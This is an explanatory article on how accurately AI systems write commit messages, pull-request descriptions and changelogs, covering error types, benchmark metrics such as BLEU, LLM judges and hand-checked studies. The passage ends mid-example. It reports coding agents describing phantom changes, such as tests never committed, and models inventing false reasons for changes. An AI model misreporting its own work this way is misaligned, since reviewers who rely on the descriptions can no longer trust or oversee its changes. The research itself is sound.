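# Accuracy of AI-generated commit messages, pull-request descriptions and changelogs

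## Change descriptions and the ways they can be wrong

A change description is a short text explaining what a change to a computer program does, such as a commit message, pull-request description, release note or changelog. Programmers used to write most of these themselves. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write many of them, and coding agents (language models that can also edit files and run commands) often write both the change and its description. How often do these descriptions misstate or leave out what the code change does, and how do developers rate and rely on them? How is people's understanding of a codebase affected when machines make the changes and people follow along mainly by reading the descriptions?

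### Who reads what, and when

A program's source code is a set of text files. Teams keep these files in a repository, which preserves every earlier version, usually with a tool called Git. A programmer records a batch of edits as a commit, and the text stored with it is called the commit message. Git can also display the diff, a line-by-line record of what a change adds and removes. Git computes the diff by comparing the files before and after the change, so it reliably shows which lines changed. However, reading a diff takes some training, and it seldom includes the reason for the change.

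Most teams require a programmer to work on a branch, a parallel copy of the program, and then open a pull request (PR), which is a proposal to merge one or more commits into the main version. The PR description is the proposal's title and body text. In a code review, colleagues then read the change, ask for corrections and accept or refuse it. By default, Google requires a "looks good to me" from one reviewer; the author may then add the change after resolving the remaining comments and obtaining the necessary approvals. If the author is an agent, that reviewer may be the only human who looks at the change.

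Reviewers read a pull-request (PR) description before the merge, when they can easily open the diff. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* that a PR description can cover several commits and is the main way to communicate with reviewers. They add that reviewers rely on it more when an agent wrote the code, because they have little other insight into how the agent worked. A PR whose code and description both come from an agent is called an agentic PR.

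Someone maintaining a program may need to trace a bug years after a change was made. Git's "blame" feature shows the last modification to each line of a file, according to GitHub's glossary, and the commit message for that modification is often the first explanation the maintainer finds. In long-lived projects such as the Linux kernel, the original developers may have left. Commit messages can then be the only remaining record of what changed and why, as Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note in *What Makes a Good Commit Message?* *Writing good CL descriptions*, Google's guide to its equivalent of the PR description, warns authors that hundreds of people may read the text over the years.

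Users are the last to read about a change, usually when they upgrade, and few of them ever open a diff. Changelogs are written for them. Keep a Changelog (2026), a widely copied set of conventions, defines a changelog as a file containing a curated list of the notable changes in each version. Release notes announce a single version and describe its main changes, often with upgrade steps.

All these readers want to know what a change does (its content) and why somebody made it (its rationale). Tian and colleagues identified these two elements by reviewing research papers and practitioners' guides and questioning 30 experienced open-source developers, about 93% of whom wanted both in a commit message. Around 44% of almost 1,600 human-written messages from five busy open-source projects lacked one or the other, even though the count was lenient. A typo fix needed no stated reason, and a link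 to an issue (an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests) counted as a reason. The rationale is harder to recover later because readers cannot reliably infer it from the changed lines. Google asks authors to record decisions that the source code does not reflect, and the Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* requires a description of the underlying problem and its impact on users.

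### One small change, described five ways

The invented diff below is from a program that downloads a report from another computer. A minus sign marks a line the change removes, a plus sign marks a line it adds, and the unmarked line stays the same.

```
  def fetch_report(url):
-     log.info("Fetching report")
-     return download(url, timeout=30)
+     return download(url, timeout=60)
```

The change doubles the timeout, which is the number of seconds the program waits for an answer before giving up. It also deletes an instruction that wrote a line to the program's log, the record engineers consult when something breaks. The five descriptions of this diff below are also invented.

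| Description | Kind of error | Does the diff expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Raise the report timeout from 30 to 60 seconds and remove the log line." | None | The diff confirms both claims |
| "Lower the report timeout from 60 to 30 seconds and remove the log line." | Misstatement | Yes: the numbers run the other way |
| "Raise the report timeout from 30 to 60 seconds, remove the log line and add tests." | Phantom change | Yes: the diff contains no test |
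| "Raise the report timeout from 30 to 60 seconds." | Omission | Yes, if the reader accounts for every line |
| "Raise the report timeout from 30 to 60 seconds and remove the log line, because the report server has become slower." | Invented reason | No |

A misstatement is a claim that the diff contradicts. A phantom change is one that the description claims but the diff does not contain. An omission is a significant part of the diff that the description leaves out. Anyone who can read the diff can find all three, but some take more effort than others. To catch the reversed timeout, a reader looks at one line. To catch the phantom tests, the reader has to search the whole diff, which is trivial here but tedious across forty files, though a list of the changed files helps. To catch the omission, the reader has to start from the diff and check whether the description covers it. Every word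 of the fourth description is true, so someone who reads only the description has no hint that anything is missing.

Omissions can also do serious damage. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of event-stream, a popular JavaScript library. In 2018, a malicious commit with a message about a routine update added a dependency (another package that the library relies on) containing hidden code to steal the keys to Bitcoin wallets. Nobody noticed for months. Given the year, it is safe to assume that a person wrote the message. The diff showed the new dependency, but the package name gave no sign of the theft, so checking a message against the diff has limits even for content.

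An invented reason is a different problem because the diff can rarely show that it is false. If a description says a timeout was doubled because the report server has become slower, the reader would need the issue, performance data or the person who asked for the change to check it. The diff would refute the reason outright if the description said the timeout was doubled "so that the program gives up sooner". *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025) makes roughly the same distinction. It classes speculation about intent that contradicts the code as inconsistent with the input, and marks as "Unsure" any case that would need facts about the particular project. Manual checks of this kind probably undercount false reasons, because the checker has no evidence against a plausible one.

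The word "hallucination" covers several of these errors. It means generated text that contradicts its input or has no support in it. GitHub's *Application card* for its AI assistant Copilot Chat uses a similar definition that includes output "unsupported by the provided context". The claim about the slower server is therefore a hallucination if nothing in the model's input supported it, even if the claim is true.

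Researchers also use the term message-code inconsistency (MCI) for any mismatch between a description and its diff. To test automatic checkers, Zhang and colleagues had a model corrupt sound commit messages in seven ways, which fit the table well. Four of them swap the name of a function, file or component, or the operation (from "add" to "remove", say), and produce a misstatement. A fifth swaps the purpose and produces an invented reason. The other two drop a real change or add one that never happened. Gong and colleagues sorted agents' mismatched PR descriptions by type and found phantom changes the most common, at 45.4%. They also needed a category that is not in the table, called placeholder, for generic or boilerplate text that was never replaced with an account of the change.

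### Where the model gets its material

The errors a model is likely to make depend a good deal on the input it receives. The simplest tools supply the diff and little else. According to GitHub, when a user asks Copilot for a pull-request summary, the system puts the raw diffs into a prompt and requests an overview. It leaves out any file with more than 400 added and deleted lines, and GitHub has observed that summaries of large pull requests cover the first 30 files and omit the rest. Some omissions therefore occur because the model never received the changes. Copilot's commit messages are likewise based on the code changes that the user has selected. Neither text updates automatically when the programmer edits the code again, so an accurate description can become false. A model given only the diff must also guess the reason for a change or leave it out.

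The obvious remedy, giving the model more text, causes errors of its own. *CoRaCMG* (2025) presents a system that finds similar past changes and shows them to the model, with their messages, as examples. The model sometimes copied an old issue number or variable name from an example into the new message, or carried over the example's intent when it did not fit the new diff. For instance, if an earlier commit had raised some other timeout because of a server migration, the model might well attribute the change from 30 to 60 seconds to the same migration. The false reason would be harder to spot because it came from a real commit. Some failures in *CoRaCMG* came instead from too little information. When a change follows from a new business rule or a plan to retire a feature, the diff does not contain enough to explain it, and the model would have needed the issue or the PR discussion.

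In principle, a coding agent is better placed to explain a change, because its input includes the request and a stated reason need not be a guess. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, for example, takes a task from an issue or a chat, studies the repository, makes a plan, edits the code on a branch and can run tests. After its first run, it summarises its changes and updates the pull request description, if there is one. But the session record may also contain abandoned plans and edits that the agent later undid, and a summary drawn from it can include tests that the agent only intended to write, or wrote but never committed. A model that receives only three changed lines has much less in its input to prompt a mention of tests. Gong and colleagues advise users to verify that agents actually commit their changes, and reviewers to check that the diff is not empty, which suggests that agents sometimes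 fail to commit them. GitHub links to the session logs in each of its agent's commit messages, so a reader who doubts a stated reason can consult them as well as the diff, though this takes much more reading.

### Accuracy, completeness, usefulness and style

A description is accurate if every claim in it is true of the change, and complete if it covers every significant part. Which parts are significant is a judgement that depends on the reader. The deleted log line belongs in the PR description because the reviewer may object to losing it. It would be clutter in a changelog for users, and Keep a Changelog advises leaving out trivial changes. The same guide warns that a changelog with only some of the notable changes can mislead as badly as having none, because readers assume it is complete. Completeness is harder to achieve for tangled changes, which mix unrelated purposes in one commit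 or pull request. The invented diff is a small example, assuming that the log line had nothing to do with the timeout.

A description can be accurate without being useful. "Update report code" is an example, and Liu and colleagues classify such truisms as "uninformative" rather than as hallucinations. The standard of Tian and colleagues requires a message to contain a reason but doesn't test whether the reason is true. The accurate description in the table therefore fails, while the one with the made-up slow server passes. Developers who rate messages without knowing the project's history could easily prefer the made-up reason too.

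Style is the easiest quality for a machine to get right. The popular Conventional Commits format requires each commit message to start with a type label, so "fix: lower report timeout to 30 seconds" follows the format even if the commit does something else.

These distinctions matter because studies that appear to measure accuracy often measure a related property instead. Benchmarks typically score a generated message by how closely it matches the reference message a human wrote for the same commit. The human often recorded only the main change, and *CoRaCMG* lists among its failures messages that strayed from the main change because the model covered secondary ones. If the human had written only "Raise the report timeout", a model that also mentioned the log line could score lower for it.

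*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), which compares agents' and humans' pull requests, also relies on similarity. One of its measures turns the PR description and the commit messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and computes how close they are. If an agent mentioned the same nonexistent tests in both texts, they would agree very well. A second measure uses the code indirectly. Another model writes a commit message from the diff, and the score is the similarity between that message and the actual one.

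Gong and colleagues score a description against the change itself by checking whether its length suits the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentions were modified, and whether its wording fits the type of task. The second check is well suited to catching the phantom tests, since no test file changed. The reversed timeout would probably pass all three checks, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their score may miss subtle mismatches.

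## Benchmark scores and why they say little about accuracy

Most published figures on machine-written commit messages come from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of past commits. A formula scores each generated message by comparing it with the commit's reference message. Because the formula never uses the diff, it can measure accuracy only indirectly, and only if the reference is accurate and a correct message would use much the same words.

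### From templates to language models

Early generators worked by rules. *ChangeScribe*, by Linares-Vásquez, Cortés-Coy and colleagues, presents a plug-in for the Eclipse programming environment that compares two versions of a Java program, works out which classes and methods changed, and fills in ready-made sentences. For one commit to the search engine Apache Solr, the programmer had written only "SOLR-2592: realtime-get support". ChangeScribe produced a numbered outline that classed the commit as a "state update modifier" and listed the removal of an unused function. Each sentence comes from an edit the tool has detected, so it should rarely describe changes that weren't made. The reason for a change is harder to get right. Linares-Vásquez and colleagues take the outline to explain that the function was dead code, whereas the programmer's title points to a new feature. The outlines also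 grew very long for large commits, so the programmer can set a threshold for leaving out the details of classes that barely affect the rest of the commit.

Jiang, Armaly and McMillan (2017), in *Automatically Generating Commit Messages from Diffs using Neural Machine Translation*, treated writing commit messages as a translation task. They trained a neural network on diffs and messages from 1,000 popular Java projects on GitHub to turn a new diff into one sentence. They scored the output with BLEU, the standard metric for machine translation. Their network scored 31.92 out of 100, compared with 3.63 for an older translation program.

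A year later, *Neural-machine-translation-based commit message generation* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2018) introduced NNGen, a program that finds the most similar diff in the training set (the commits available to learn from) and returns that commit's message unchanged. Its BLEU score was 21% higher than the network's. It took about half a minute on an ordinary processor, while the network had needed a day or more of training on a graphics card. Later systems such as *ATOM* (2019) combined retrieval with neural generation. Large language models then made special training on commits unnecessary, since they can write a message from a prompt.

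BLEU stayed in use through these changes of method. *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 generators, 13 of which were evaluated with BLEU. The other three were rule-based tools whose developers relied on human raters alone.

### How BLEU scores a message

BLEU counts shared runs of words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and the usual version, BLEU-4, uses runs of one to four. For each length, divide the number of n-grams in the generated message that also occur in the reference by the total number of n-grams in the generated message. (A repeated word counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference.) This gives four precisions, p1 to p4. Then take their geometric mean, which is the fourth root of their product, and multiply it by a brevity penalty, BP, so that a program cannot score well with one or two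 safe words. If c is the length of the generated message and r the length of the reference:

```
BLEU-4 = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

BP = 1              if c > r
BP = e^(1 − r/c)    if c ≤ r
```

Suppose a program crashes when its parser, which works out the structure of a text, receives no input. A programmer fixes the bug and writes "Fix null pointer in parser". A commit-message generator writes "Fix null pointer in lexer", which names a different component, the one that splits the text into words.

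| Length of run | Runs in the generated message | Runs also in the reference | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 5 | 4 | 4/5 |
| 2 words | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| 3 words | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 4 words | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The messages are equally long, so BP is 1. The product of the precisions is 0.2, and its fourth root is about 0.67, or 67 on the 100-point scale that most papers use. The generated message gets this score even though it would send a maintainer to the wrong component. Another generator writes "Guard against missing input when parsing", which is correct but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

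*On the Evaluation of Commit Message Generation Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) includes a real error of this kind. A programmer had fixed a bug in a method called setIndices, but a neural model wrote that the fix was in setVertices, a method whose name appeared in the header line of the diff. The model's message had nine tokens (the words and symbols, including brackets and full stops, that the formula compares), and all of them except setVertices occur in the reference.

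Published scores usually pool the counts over a whole test set (the commits held back for scoring), which hides how the errors are distributed. Jiang and colleagues asked 20 people, 18 of them professional programmers, to rate how close generated messages came in meaning to their references, from 0 to 7. The most common ratings were the two extremes, with 248 of the 983 messages getting 0 and 234 getting 7. The BLEU score of 31.92 doesn't show this split. The raters didn't check accuracy either, because each page of the survey showed them two messages and no diff. The instructions recommended a 6 for "Added X to readme" against "edit readme".

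Tao and colleagues found three variants of BLEU in use. B-Moses treats capitals and small letters as different. B-Norm ignores case and adds 1 to both counts for runs of two or more words, so the score does not fall to 0 just because no run of a given length matches. B-Norm raises the lexer message's score from 0.67 to 0.75. If the generator had written "fix" with a small f, B-Norm would still give 0.75, but B-Moses would give 0 because no run of four words would match. The three variants disagreed in many of the comparisons that Tao and colleagues ran, so the choice of variant can affect which model scores higher. Tao and colleagues recommend B-Norm, which agreed best with human scores.

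### Flaws in the test data

Because NNGen only copies, its success raised doubts about how the neural network had achieved its score. Liu, Xia and colleagues graded 200 of the network's messages and judged 71 good. They found a nearly identical message in the training set for 70 of the 71, and most of the diffs for the good messages also closely resembled training diffs.

They also found that about 16% of the messages in the dataset were noise. Some came from automatic tools, and others were trivial, such as "update readme.md". When they removed this noise and retrained the network, its BLEU score fell from 31.92 to 14.19. That is a large drop for losing a sixth of the data, presumably because a program can reproduce a standard phrase word for word and get a perfect score. The same effect might explain why the network originally scored 43.33 on diffs of more than 75 tokens and only 6.46 on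 those of 25 or fewer, although short changes ought to be easier to describe. Jiang and colleagues suggested that the network had trained on more long diffs. But the share of matching four-word runs also jumped from 7.6% in the second-longest group of diffs to 42.3% in the longest, which looks more like the result of repeated phrases.

Randomly splitting commits into training and test sets makes copying easier, because the training set can then contain later commits from the same project, in the same house style and perhaps about the same piece of work. Tao and colleagues got much worse scores when they trained models on earlier commits and tested them on later ones. Scores also fell when the test projects were absent from the training set. The *ATOM* paper reports that its system beat the others with both kinds of split, but it questions whether splitting by project suits the task, since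 changes in one project may not appear in another. That objection is weak if the aim is a tool that works in new projects. Etemadi (2020), in *On the Relevance of Cross-project Learning with Nearest Neighbours*, found that NNGen mostly gained nothing from other projects' commits, and that a simpler variant without them scored higher. Much of NNGen's success must then come from repetition within each project. The problem is harder to control with large language models, because their training data probably already includes public GitHub histories, which no split of the benchmark can remove.

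Limits on length narrow the test further. Jiang and colleagues kept only diffs of up to 100 tokens and messages of up to 30, which cut 1.8 million commits to 75,000, or about 4%. The diff limit accounted for nearly all of the reduction, since 98% of the messages were short enough. Earlier research cited by Zeng and colleagues put the median diff at 632 tokens, so these scores describe unusually small changes. They also cover only the first sentence of each message, while programmers often put the reason for a change further down. *Automatic Commit Message Generation*, a critical review of the field, lists the limit on diff size and the restriction to the subject line among the main weaknesses of the generators it examined, and warns that noisy data may inflate their results.

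Filtering the messages reduces noise but changes what the score measures. Jiang and colleagues kept only messages that open with a verb and its object, like "delete a method". When they trained a second network without this filter, it scored 32.81 on the filtered test set and 23.10 on an unfiltered one. Some of the unfiltered reference messages were only strings of letters and digits, and the network had learned to produce those too. For a commit the programmer had described as "Run only on jdk7 for the moment", it generated two such strings.

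CommitBench, a dataset published in 2024, has more careful filters. Zeng and colleagues report that it takes account of licences, removes messages written by bots, and strips out private data. Its standard version allows 512 tokens per commit and a longer version allows 2,048. They drew 400 commits from the longer version and still had to delete leftover issue numbers and personal names by hand. They also replaced commits that only reversed an earlier one. Six developers then rated the human-written messages from 0 to 4 on how well they captured the change, and 164 of the 400 averaged below 2.5. Automatic filters that remove bot messages still let through vague human ones such as "fix a bug", and a generated message that describes the bug properly then scores lower because its extra words don't match the human one.

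*Revisiting Learning-based Commit Message Generation* (Dong, Lou and colleagues, 2023) examined five neural generators on a popular set of 90,661 Java commits. Between 86% and 90% of the generated messages fitted one of four simple patterns, such as "Fix ... in ..." or "Remove unused ...", compared with 47% of the human-written messages. In one case, the programmer wrote that the code now trimmed a script before compiling it, but all five generators produced a vague "Fix" message. The best generator, FIRA, scored 23.57 when the human-written message also fitted one of the patterns and 12.17 when it did not.

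Dong and colleagues then replaced every token of each diff with the mark at the start of its line, so that the models received only a sequence of pluses, minuses and blanks. FIRA's BLEU score fell only from 17.48, the best on that benchmark, to 15.42. That is 88% of its original score, and still higher than two of the other generators scored with the full code. The marks can suggest that a programmer added or removed something, which is often enough to choose between "Add" and "Remove", but they don't show whether the bug was in the parser or the lexer, or whether a timeout went up or down. Today's language models certainly make more use of the code than these generators did, but a score that depends so little on the code is a poor way to show it.

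### Other formulas, and what users change

Researchers have tried other measures of similarity. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that two messages share in the same order. METEOR also counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches. BERTScore and SBERT compare embeddings, so two messages can score well without sharing a word. But a message that says "lexer" when it should say "parser" can also score well, because the two words are likely to have similar embeddings.

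To test such formulas, Zeng and colleagues paired each of their 400 commits with a machine-written message and had the same six developers rate it. The raters scored the descriptions of what changed and why separately, without knowing whether a person or a model had written the message. Zeng and colleagues compared the formulas with these ratings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the messages in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. BLEU's correlation was 0.08 for what changed and 0.10 for why. METEOR did best among the formulas, with 0.42 and 0.20. BLEU had done better in an earlier test, where its best variant reached 0.62 against ratings collected by Tao and colleagues. Part of the gap may be because Zeng and colleagues used BLEU on single messages, where it is weakest, and because language models vary their wording more than the older generators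 did.

When METEOR and the human raters disagreed, METEOR almost always gave the lower score. Zeng and colleagues found 101 messages that people rated highly for what changed and METEOR scored low, but only one case of the reverse. Sometimes the reference was poor, but more often one message described the change by its function and the other by the code it touched. False messages with high scores, like the lexer error, were therefore rare in this sample. This is only somewhat reassuring, because a false message must closely resemble the reference to score high, and messages from language models seldom do.

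Tsvetkov, Eliseeva and colleagues (2024) used a more practical standard in *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Commit Message Generation*. They tested which formula for comparing a generated message with an independently written one best predicts how much editing the generated message will need. JetBrains, the maker of programming tools where they mainly work, measures the quality of its generated messages by edit distance, the number of characters a user inserts, deletes or replaces before committing. JetBrains doesn't store its users' final messages, so eleven researchers and doctoral students edited messages that GPT-4 had written for 15 commits until each was "good enough to publish", which produced 57 edited messages. A newer version of GPT-4 imitated the process to create 599 more pairs of generated and edited messages.

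| Measure | What changed, Zeng and colleagues | Why it changed, Zeng and colleagues | Amount of editing, Tsvetkov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.17 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.28 | 0.07 | −0.26 |
| METEOR | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| BERTScore | 0.21 | 0.12 | −0.26 |
| Edit distance | not tested | not tested | 0.74 |

In the last column, a useful similarity score should have a strongly negative value, because better messages need less editing. Edit distance should have a positive value, because it counts differences. It did much better than the other metrics, but much of its lead comes from message length. GPT-4's messages averaged 636 characters, compared with 282 for the edited versions and 204 for the original programmers' messages. A long message has a large edit distance from any short text, and editors cut it heavily whether or not it is accurate.

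Companies can reasonably try to reduce editing effort, but it tracks accuracy poorly. Correcting "lexer" to "parser" takes four character edits, while cutting an accurate message from 636 characters to 282 takes at least 354. Logs from one month in the spring of 2024 show that users of JetBrains' Python editor left 78% of the generated messages unchanged. Tsvetkov and colleagues suggest that these messages may have been good enough, or that users may not have thought them worth the effort of checking and editing. If a user commits a false message without reading it, its edit distance is 0, the best possible result.

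### A language model as the judge

The obvious alternative is to judge the message against the diff, without a reference. Human raters can do this, but Zeng and colleagues' raters took about six days to score the 800 messages. The researchers' main proposal is to use a language model instead. The prompt contains the diff, the message, definitions of the two qualities and the criteria for each score from 0 to 4. After trying four models with several kinds of prompt, the researchers chose GPT-4 with a prompt that asked it to reason step by step, included examples of good and bad messages, and requested both scores at once.

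GPT-4's scores correlated with the human averages at 0.65 for what changed and 0.78 for why. Pairs of human raters agreed at between 0.62 and 0.73 on what changed. Scoring all 800 messages took under an hour and cost about eight cents per message. When GPT-4 scored the same message again, it gave the same score about three-quarters of the time, and the score rarely changed by more than one point. GPT-4 is therefore a far better measure of general quality than BLEU. It may be biased towards machine-written text, though. In 25 pairs that people had rated equally on what changed, GPT-4 scored the machine-written message 0.32 points higher on average. With so few pairs this could be chance, but GPT-4 had also written a third of the generated messages that it graded.

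The correlations don't show whether the judge can detect false statements. The raters scored how well a message "accurately captures the changes", which mixes truth with completeness and clarity. A rater could reasonably give a 1 to "Update report code", which is true but nearly useless, and also to "Lower the report timeout from 60 to 30 seconds", written for a change that raised it from 30 to 60. If the judge did the same, it would agree perfectly with the rater, but the scores wouldn't show which message was false. Averaging the ratings can also hide a false claim. If five raters miss it and give the message a 4, while a sixth notices it and gives a 1, the average is 3.5.

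A judge's scores can correlate highly with human ratings even if the judge fails completely on rare errors, which matter a great deal to anyone who relies on commit messages. For example, human raters might put the five false messages in a set of 100 at the bottom, while the judge puts them at the top and ranks the other 95 in the same order as the humans. The Spearman correlation would still be about 0.71, higher than GPT-4's 0.65 for what changed. This is an extreme case, and there is no sign that GPT-4 behaves like this, but a correlation of 0.65 doesn't rule it out.

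The stronger result, 0.78 for why, is even less informative about accuracy. GPT-4 could check the message only against the diff, so it could seldom have recognised an invented reason such as the slower report server. The human raters could consult the repository, which might reveal the real reason for only some commits. Many messages give no reason at all, which is reflected in GPT-4's average score of only 1.42 out of 4 for the human-written ones. Much of the agreement may therefore come from noticing whether a message gives a reason, which is far easier than checking whether that reason is true.

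Zeng and colleagues tested how the judge responds to changes of wording. They had GPT-4 paraphrase the human-written messages, checked by hand that the meaning was preserved, and found that the scores mostly stayed within a point. They did not test factual judgement, which would require changing a single word to alter the meaning, such as "parser" to "lexer" or "raise" to "lower". A good judge should lower its score sharply after such a change, even though nearly all the text is the same. The study also used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models may well be better judges. But higher agreement with the same ratings would not show whether they are better at detecting false statements, because those ratings have no separate mark for a false statement.

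## Hand-checked samples: how often generated commit messages misstate the diff

To find out how many commit messages are false, someone has to read each one next to its diff. This is slow, and only two studies appear to have done it for enough machine-written messages to give an error rate. Lopes, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Commit Messages in the Age of Large Language Models*, judged 17% of the messages from an early version of ChatGPT to be incorrect. Liu and colleagues (2025) found hallucinations in 14% to 22% of the messages from three much smaller models. There seems to be no comparable figure for the models programmers use now.

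### ChatGPT in early 2023

Lopes and colleagues randomly selected 108 diffs from two existing collections of commits. Around January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, they pasted each diff into a new ChatGPT chat and asked for a commit message and a justification for the change. For comparison, they drew 100 messages from four older generators, including NNGen and FIRA. Some of the authors then reviewed all the messages together, counting a message as correct if it accurately described the changes in the diff, even if it differed from what the programmer had written.

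By this standard, 83% of ChatGPT's messages were correct, compared with 13% of the older generators'. The older generators' messages had a median length of 19 characters and often named the wrong thing. For a change that a programmer described as "Added joscar JAR" (a JAR is a packaged Java library), one generator wrote "Added missing JNA jar". ChatGPT's messages had a median length of 381 characters and always included a reason, because the prompt required one.

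Lopes and colleagues also judged 42% of ChatGPT's messages to be better than the originals, partly because the originals were poor. They found many of the originals incomplete or wrong, and rarely saw one that accurately summarized a non-trivial change. They didn't publish the percentage of human messages that were correct, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT's 83% was better or worse than the programmers' rate.

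As an outside check, ten master's students with at least two years of version control experience judged five of the messages, chosen at random. The majority agreed with the authors on whether each message was correct, but five messages are too few to show much about the other 203.

Two authors also sorted ChatGPT's mistakes into five kinds. The last column of the table comes from a smaller test on incomplete diffs, described below.

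| | 108 complete diffs | 42 diffs without line ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Correct messages | 83% | 45% |
| Missing context: the message misses the point for lack of facts about the project | 35% | 14% |
| Truism: the message includes statements that are trivially true | 11% | 24% |
| Misread diff | 9% | 26% |
| Hallucination: the message makes too many unsupported statements | 6% | 21% |
| Literal reading: the message treats text about code as a change to code | 3% | 7% |

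About 18 messages (17%) were incorrect. Misread diffs, hallucinations and literal readings add up to 19 cases, and some messages had more than one problem, so these could account for nearly all of the incorrect messages. Missing context was much more common, with 38 cases. At least 20 of those must have been in messages that the authors counted as correct, so a message could be rated correct even if it missed the purpose of the change.

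Some of ChatGPT's misreadings were omissions. When a diff was long and varied, ChatGPT tended to describe only parts of it, usually the beginning, and could miss the main change. But it also misread some diffs that changed only one line.

### A plausible reason that the dates refute

The study began with a single commit to Android. In a method called `close()`, the programmer had replaced a call to a database cursor's `deactivate()` method with a call to the cursor's `close()` method. A cursor is an object that a program uses to step through the results of a query. ChatGPT described the change correctly, then explained that `deactivate()` was no longer the right way to close a cursor in the current version of Android.

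Nothing in the diff mentioned a change to Android, so Lopes and colleagues checked whether there had been one. They found that Android's developers had deprecated `deactivate()`, meaning they had advised programmers to stop using it. The programmer's original message gave a different reason, that the old call seemed to be a long-standing copy-and-paste bug. For a while the researchers thought ChatGPT might have worked out something the programmer had forgotten to mention.

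Then they compared the dates and found that the programmer had made the commit in March 2010, but Android had not deprecated `deactivate()` until July 2012. ChatGPT had probably learned about the deprecation from its training data and used it to explain a change made more than two years earlier. A reader who checked the Android documentation would have found support for this false reason, and could have refuted it only with the project's history or the programmer's own message.

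The researchers traced several commits back to their projects but did not investigate every commit this way. They may also have been lenient about reasons. One of the messages they present as excellent describes a commit that replaced `sort` with `sorted`. The programmer had explained that `sort` threw an error. ChatGPT didn't mention this, and guessed that the change was likely meant to keep the sorting consistent and that `sorted` was likely more efficient. The 83% is therefore better evidence of how accurately ChatGPT described changes than of how accurately it explained the reasons for them.

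Lopes and colleagues also tested whether a programmer could correct the mistakes. They chose 22 diffs that had produced bad messages and gave ChatGPT a short factual hint about each, such as a note that the change had also removed a certain keyword. The new messages fixed the original problem every time, but eight introduced another. In one case, ChatGPT first described a change to a log message as protecting users' privacy, when its purpose was to make the logs smaller. After the hint, it gave the right reason but kept the claim about sensitive data. These corrections also require a programmer to notice the mistake and know the right answer.

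### What happens when the diff is incomplete

Lopes and colleagues gave ChatGPT 42 diffs from NNGen's dataset, and only 45% of its messages were correct. It misread about a quarter of the diffs. The diffs were complete except for the line ranges, which the dataset omits. A diff normally gives these in a header above each block of changes. For example, `@@ -1,3 +1,5 @@` means that the block starts at line 1 and covers three lines of the old file and five of the new one.

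Lopes and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had learned the standard format and did much worse when the input departed from it. The drop from 83% is too large to be chance, even with 42 diffs. However, these diffs came from a different collection, so some of the drop may be due to harder diffs. Lopes and colleagues don't report how ChatGPT did on the same diffs with the line ranges restored. Anyone building a tool that trims diffs before passing them to a model would need to run that comparison, preferably on a current model.

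The authors judged that 67% of these messages conveyed the same general information as the programmer's message, compared with 66% for the complete diffs. Correctness had nearly halved, but similarity to the human message had barely changed, even though people rather than a formula judged it.

### A flowchart for finding hallucinations

Liu and colleagues checked three models that they had trained further on CommitBench, a dataset of filtered GitHub commits. CCT5 specialises in code changes and has 220 million parameters. The other two, Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), are general models. Each model wrote one message for each of the same 268 commits, for a total of 804 messages.

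Two annotators, both authors of the paper, followed a flowchart:

1. Does the message mean the same as the programmer's message? If so, it is not a hallucination.
2. If it means something else, does it clearly deviate from the diff, the task or its own logic? If it doesn't, the annotator marks it as informative or uninformative. If the answer depends on facts about the project, the annotator marks it "Unsure".
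3. If it does deviate, how? It may conflict with the diff, contradict itself, copy the input, fail to do the task, or go wrong in some other way. All of these count as hallucinations.

| Label | CCT5 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning as the programmer's message | 11.2% | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| Informative | 48.1% | 42.5% | 44.4% |
| Uninformative | 15.7% | 7.1% | 9.7% |
| Unsure | 5.6% | 16.4% | 15.3% |
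| Hallucination | 19.5% | 21.6% | 14.2% |

Most of the hallucinations were conflicts with the diff, which appeared in 13.1% to 19.8% of messages, depending on the model. Hardly any messages contradicted themselves or copied the input.

Llama's rate would be 21.6% if all its "Unsure" messages were true and 38% if all were false, so the real figure is presumably somewhere between. The two larger models had nearly three times as many "Unsure" messages as CCT5, perhaps because they gave reasons more often. The Android message would probably have been marked "Unsure" too, since the diff neither supports nor contradicts the reason it gives.

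The flowchart doesn't count omissions. An "informative" message must say something specific about what changed, but it can be incomplete and leave out the reason. Because of the first step, the annotators also would not have counted a false message as a hallucination if it matched what the programmer wrote.

### How reliable the labels are

The annotators began with two practice rounds of 150 messages each for commit messages and code reviews, labelling independently before comparing results. Their agreement on commit messages, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.30 in the first round and 0.38 in the second. It rose to 0.96 after discussion. The annotators then divided the remaining messages and checked each other's work.

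The 0.96 shows that two people could agree after discussing their disagreements, but another pair might have settled on different answers. The low early figures may also exaggerate how much raters disagreed about accuracy, because disagreements over whether a message was "informative" would lower kappa too. Still, it is clearly hard to judge whether a short message fits a diff.

One of the paper's own examples illustrates this. It comes from Nomad, a program that runs software across a group of servers. The servers use a protocol called Raft to agree on shared data, and a file called `peers.json` helps them recover after a failure. Simplified, the diff is:

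```
- configuration = ReadPeersJSON(peersFile)
+ if ProtocolVersion < 3 {
+     configuration = ReadPeersJSON(peersFile)
+ } else {
+     configuration = ReadConfigJSON(peersFile)
+ }
```

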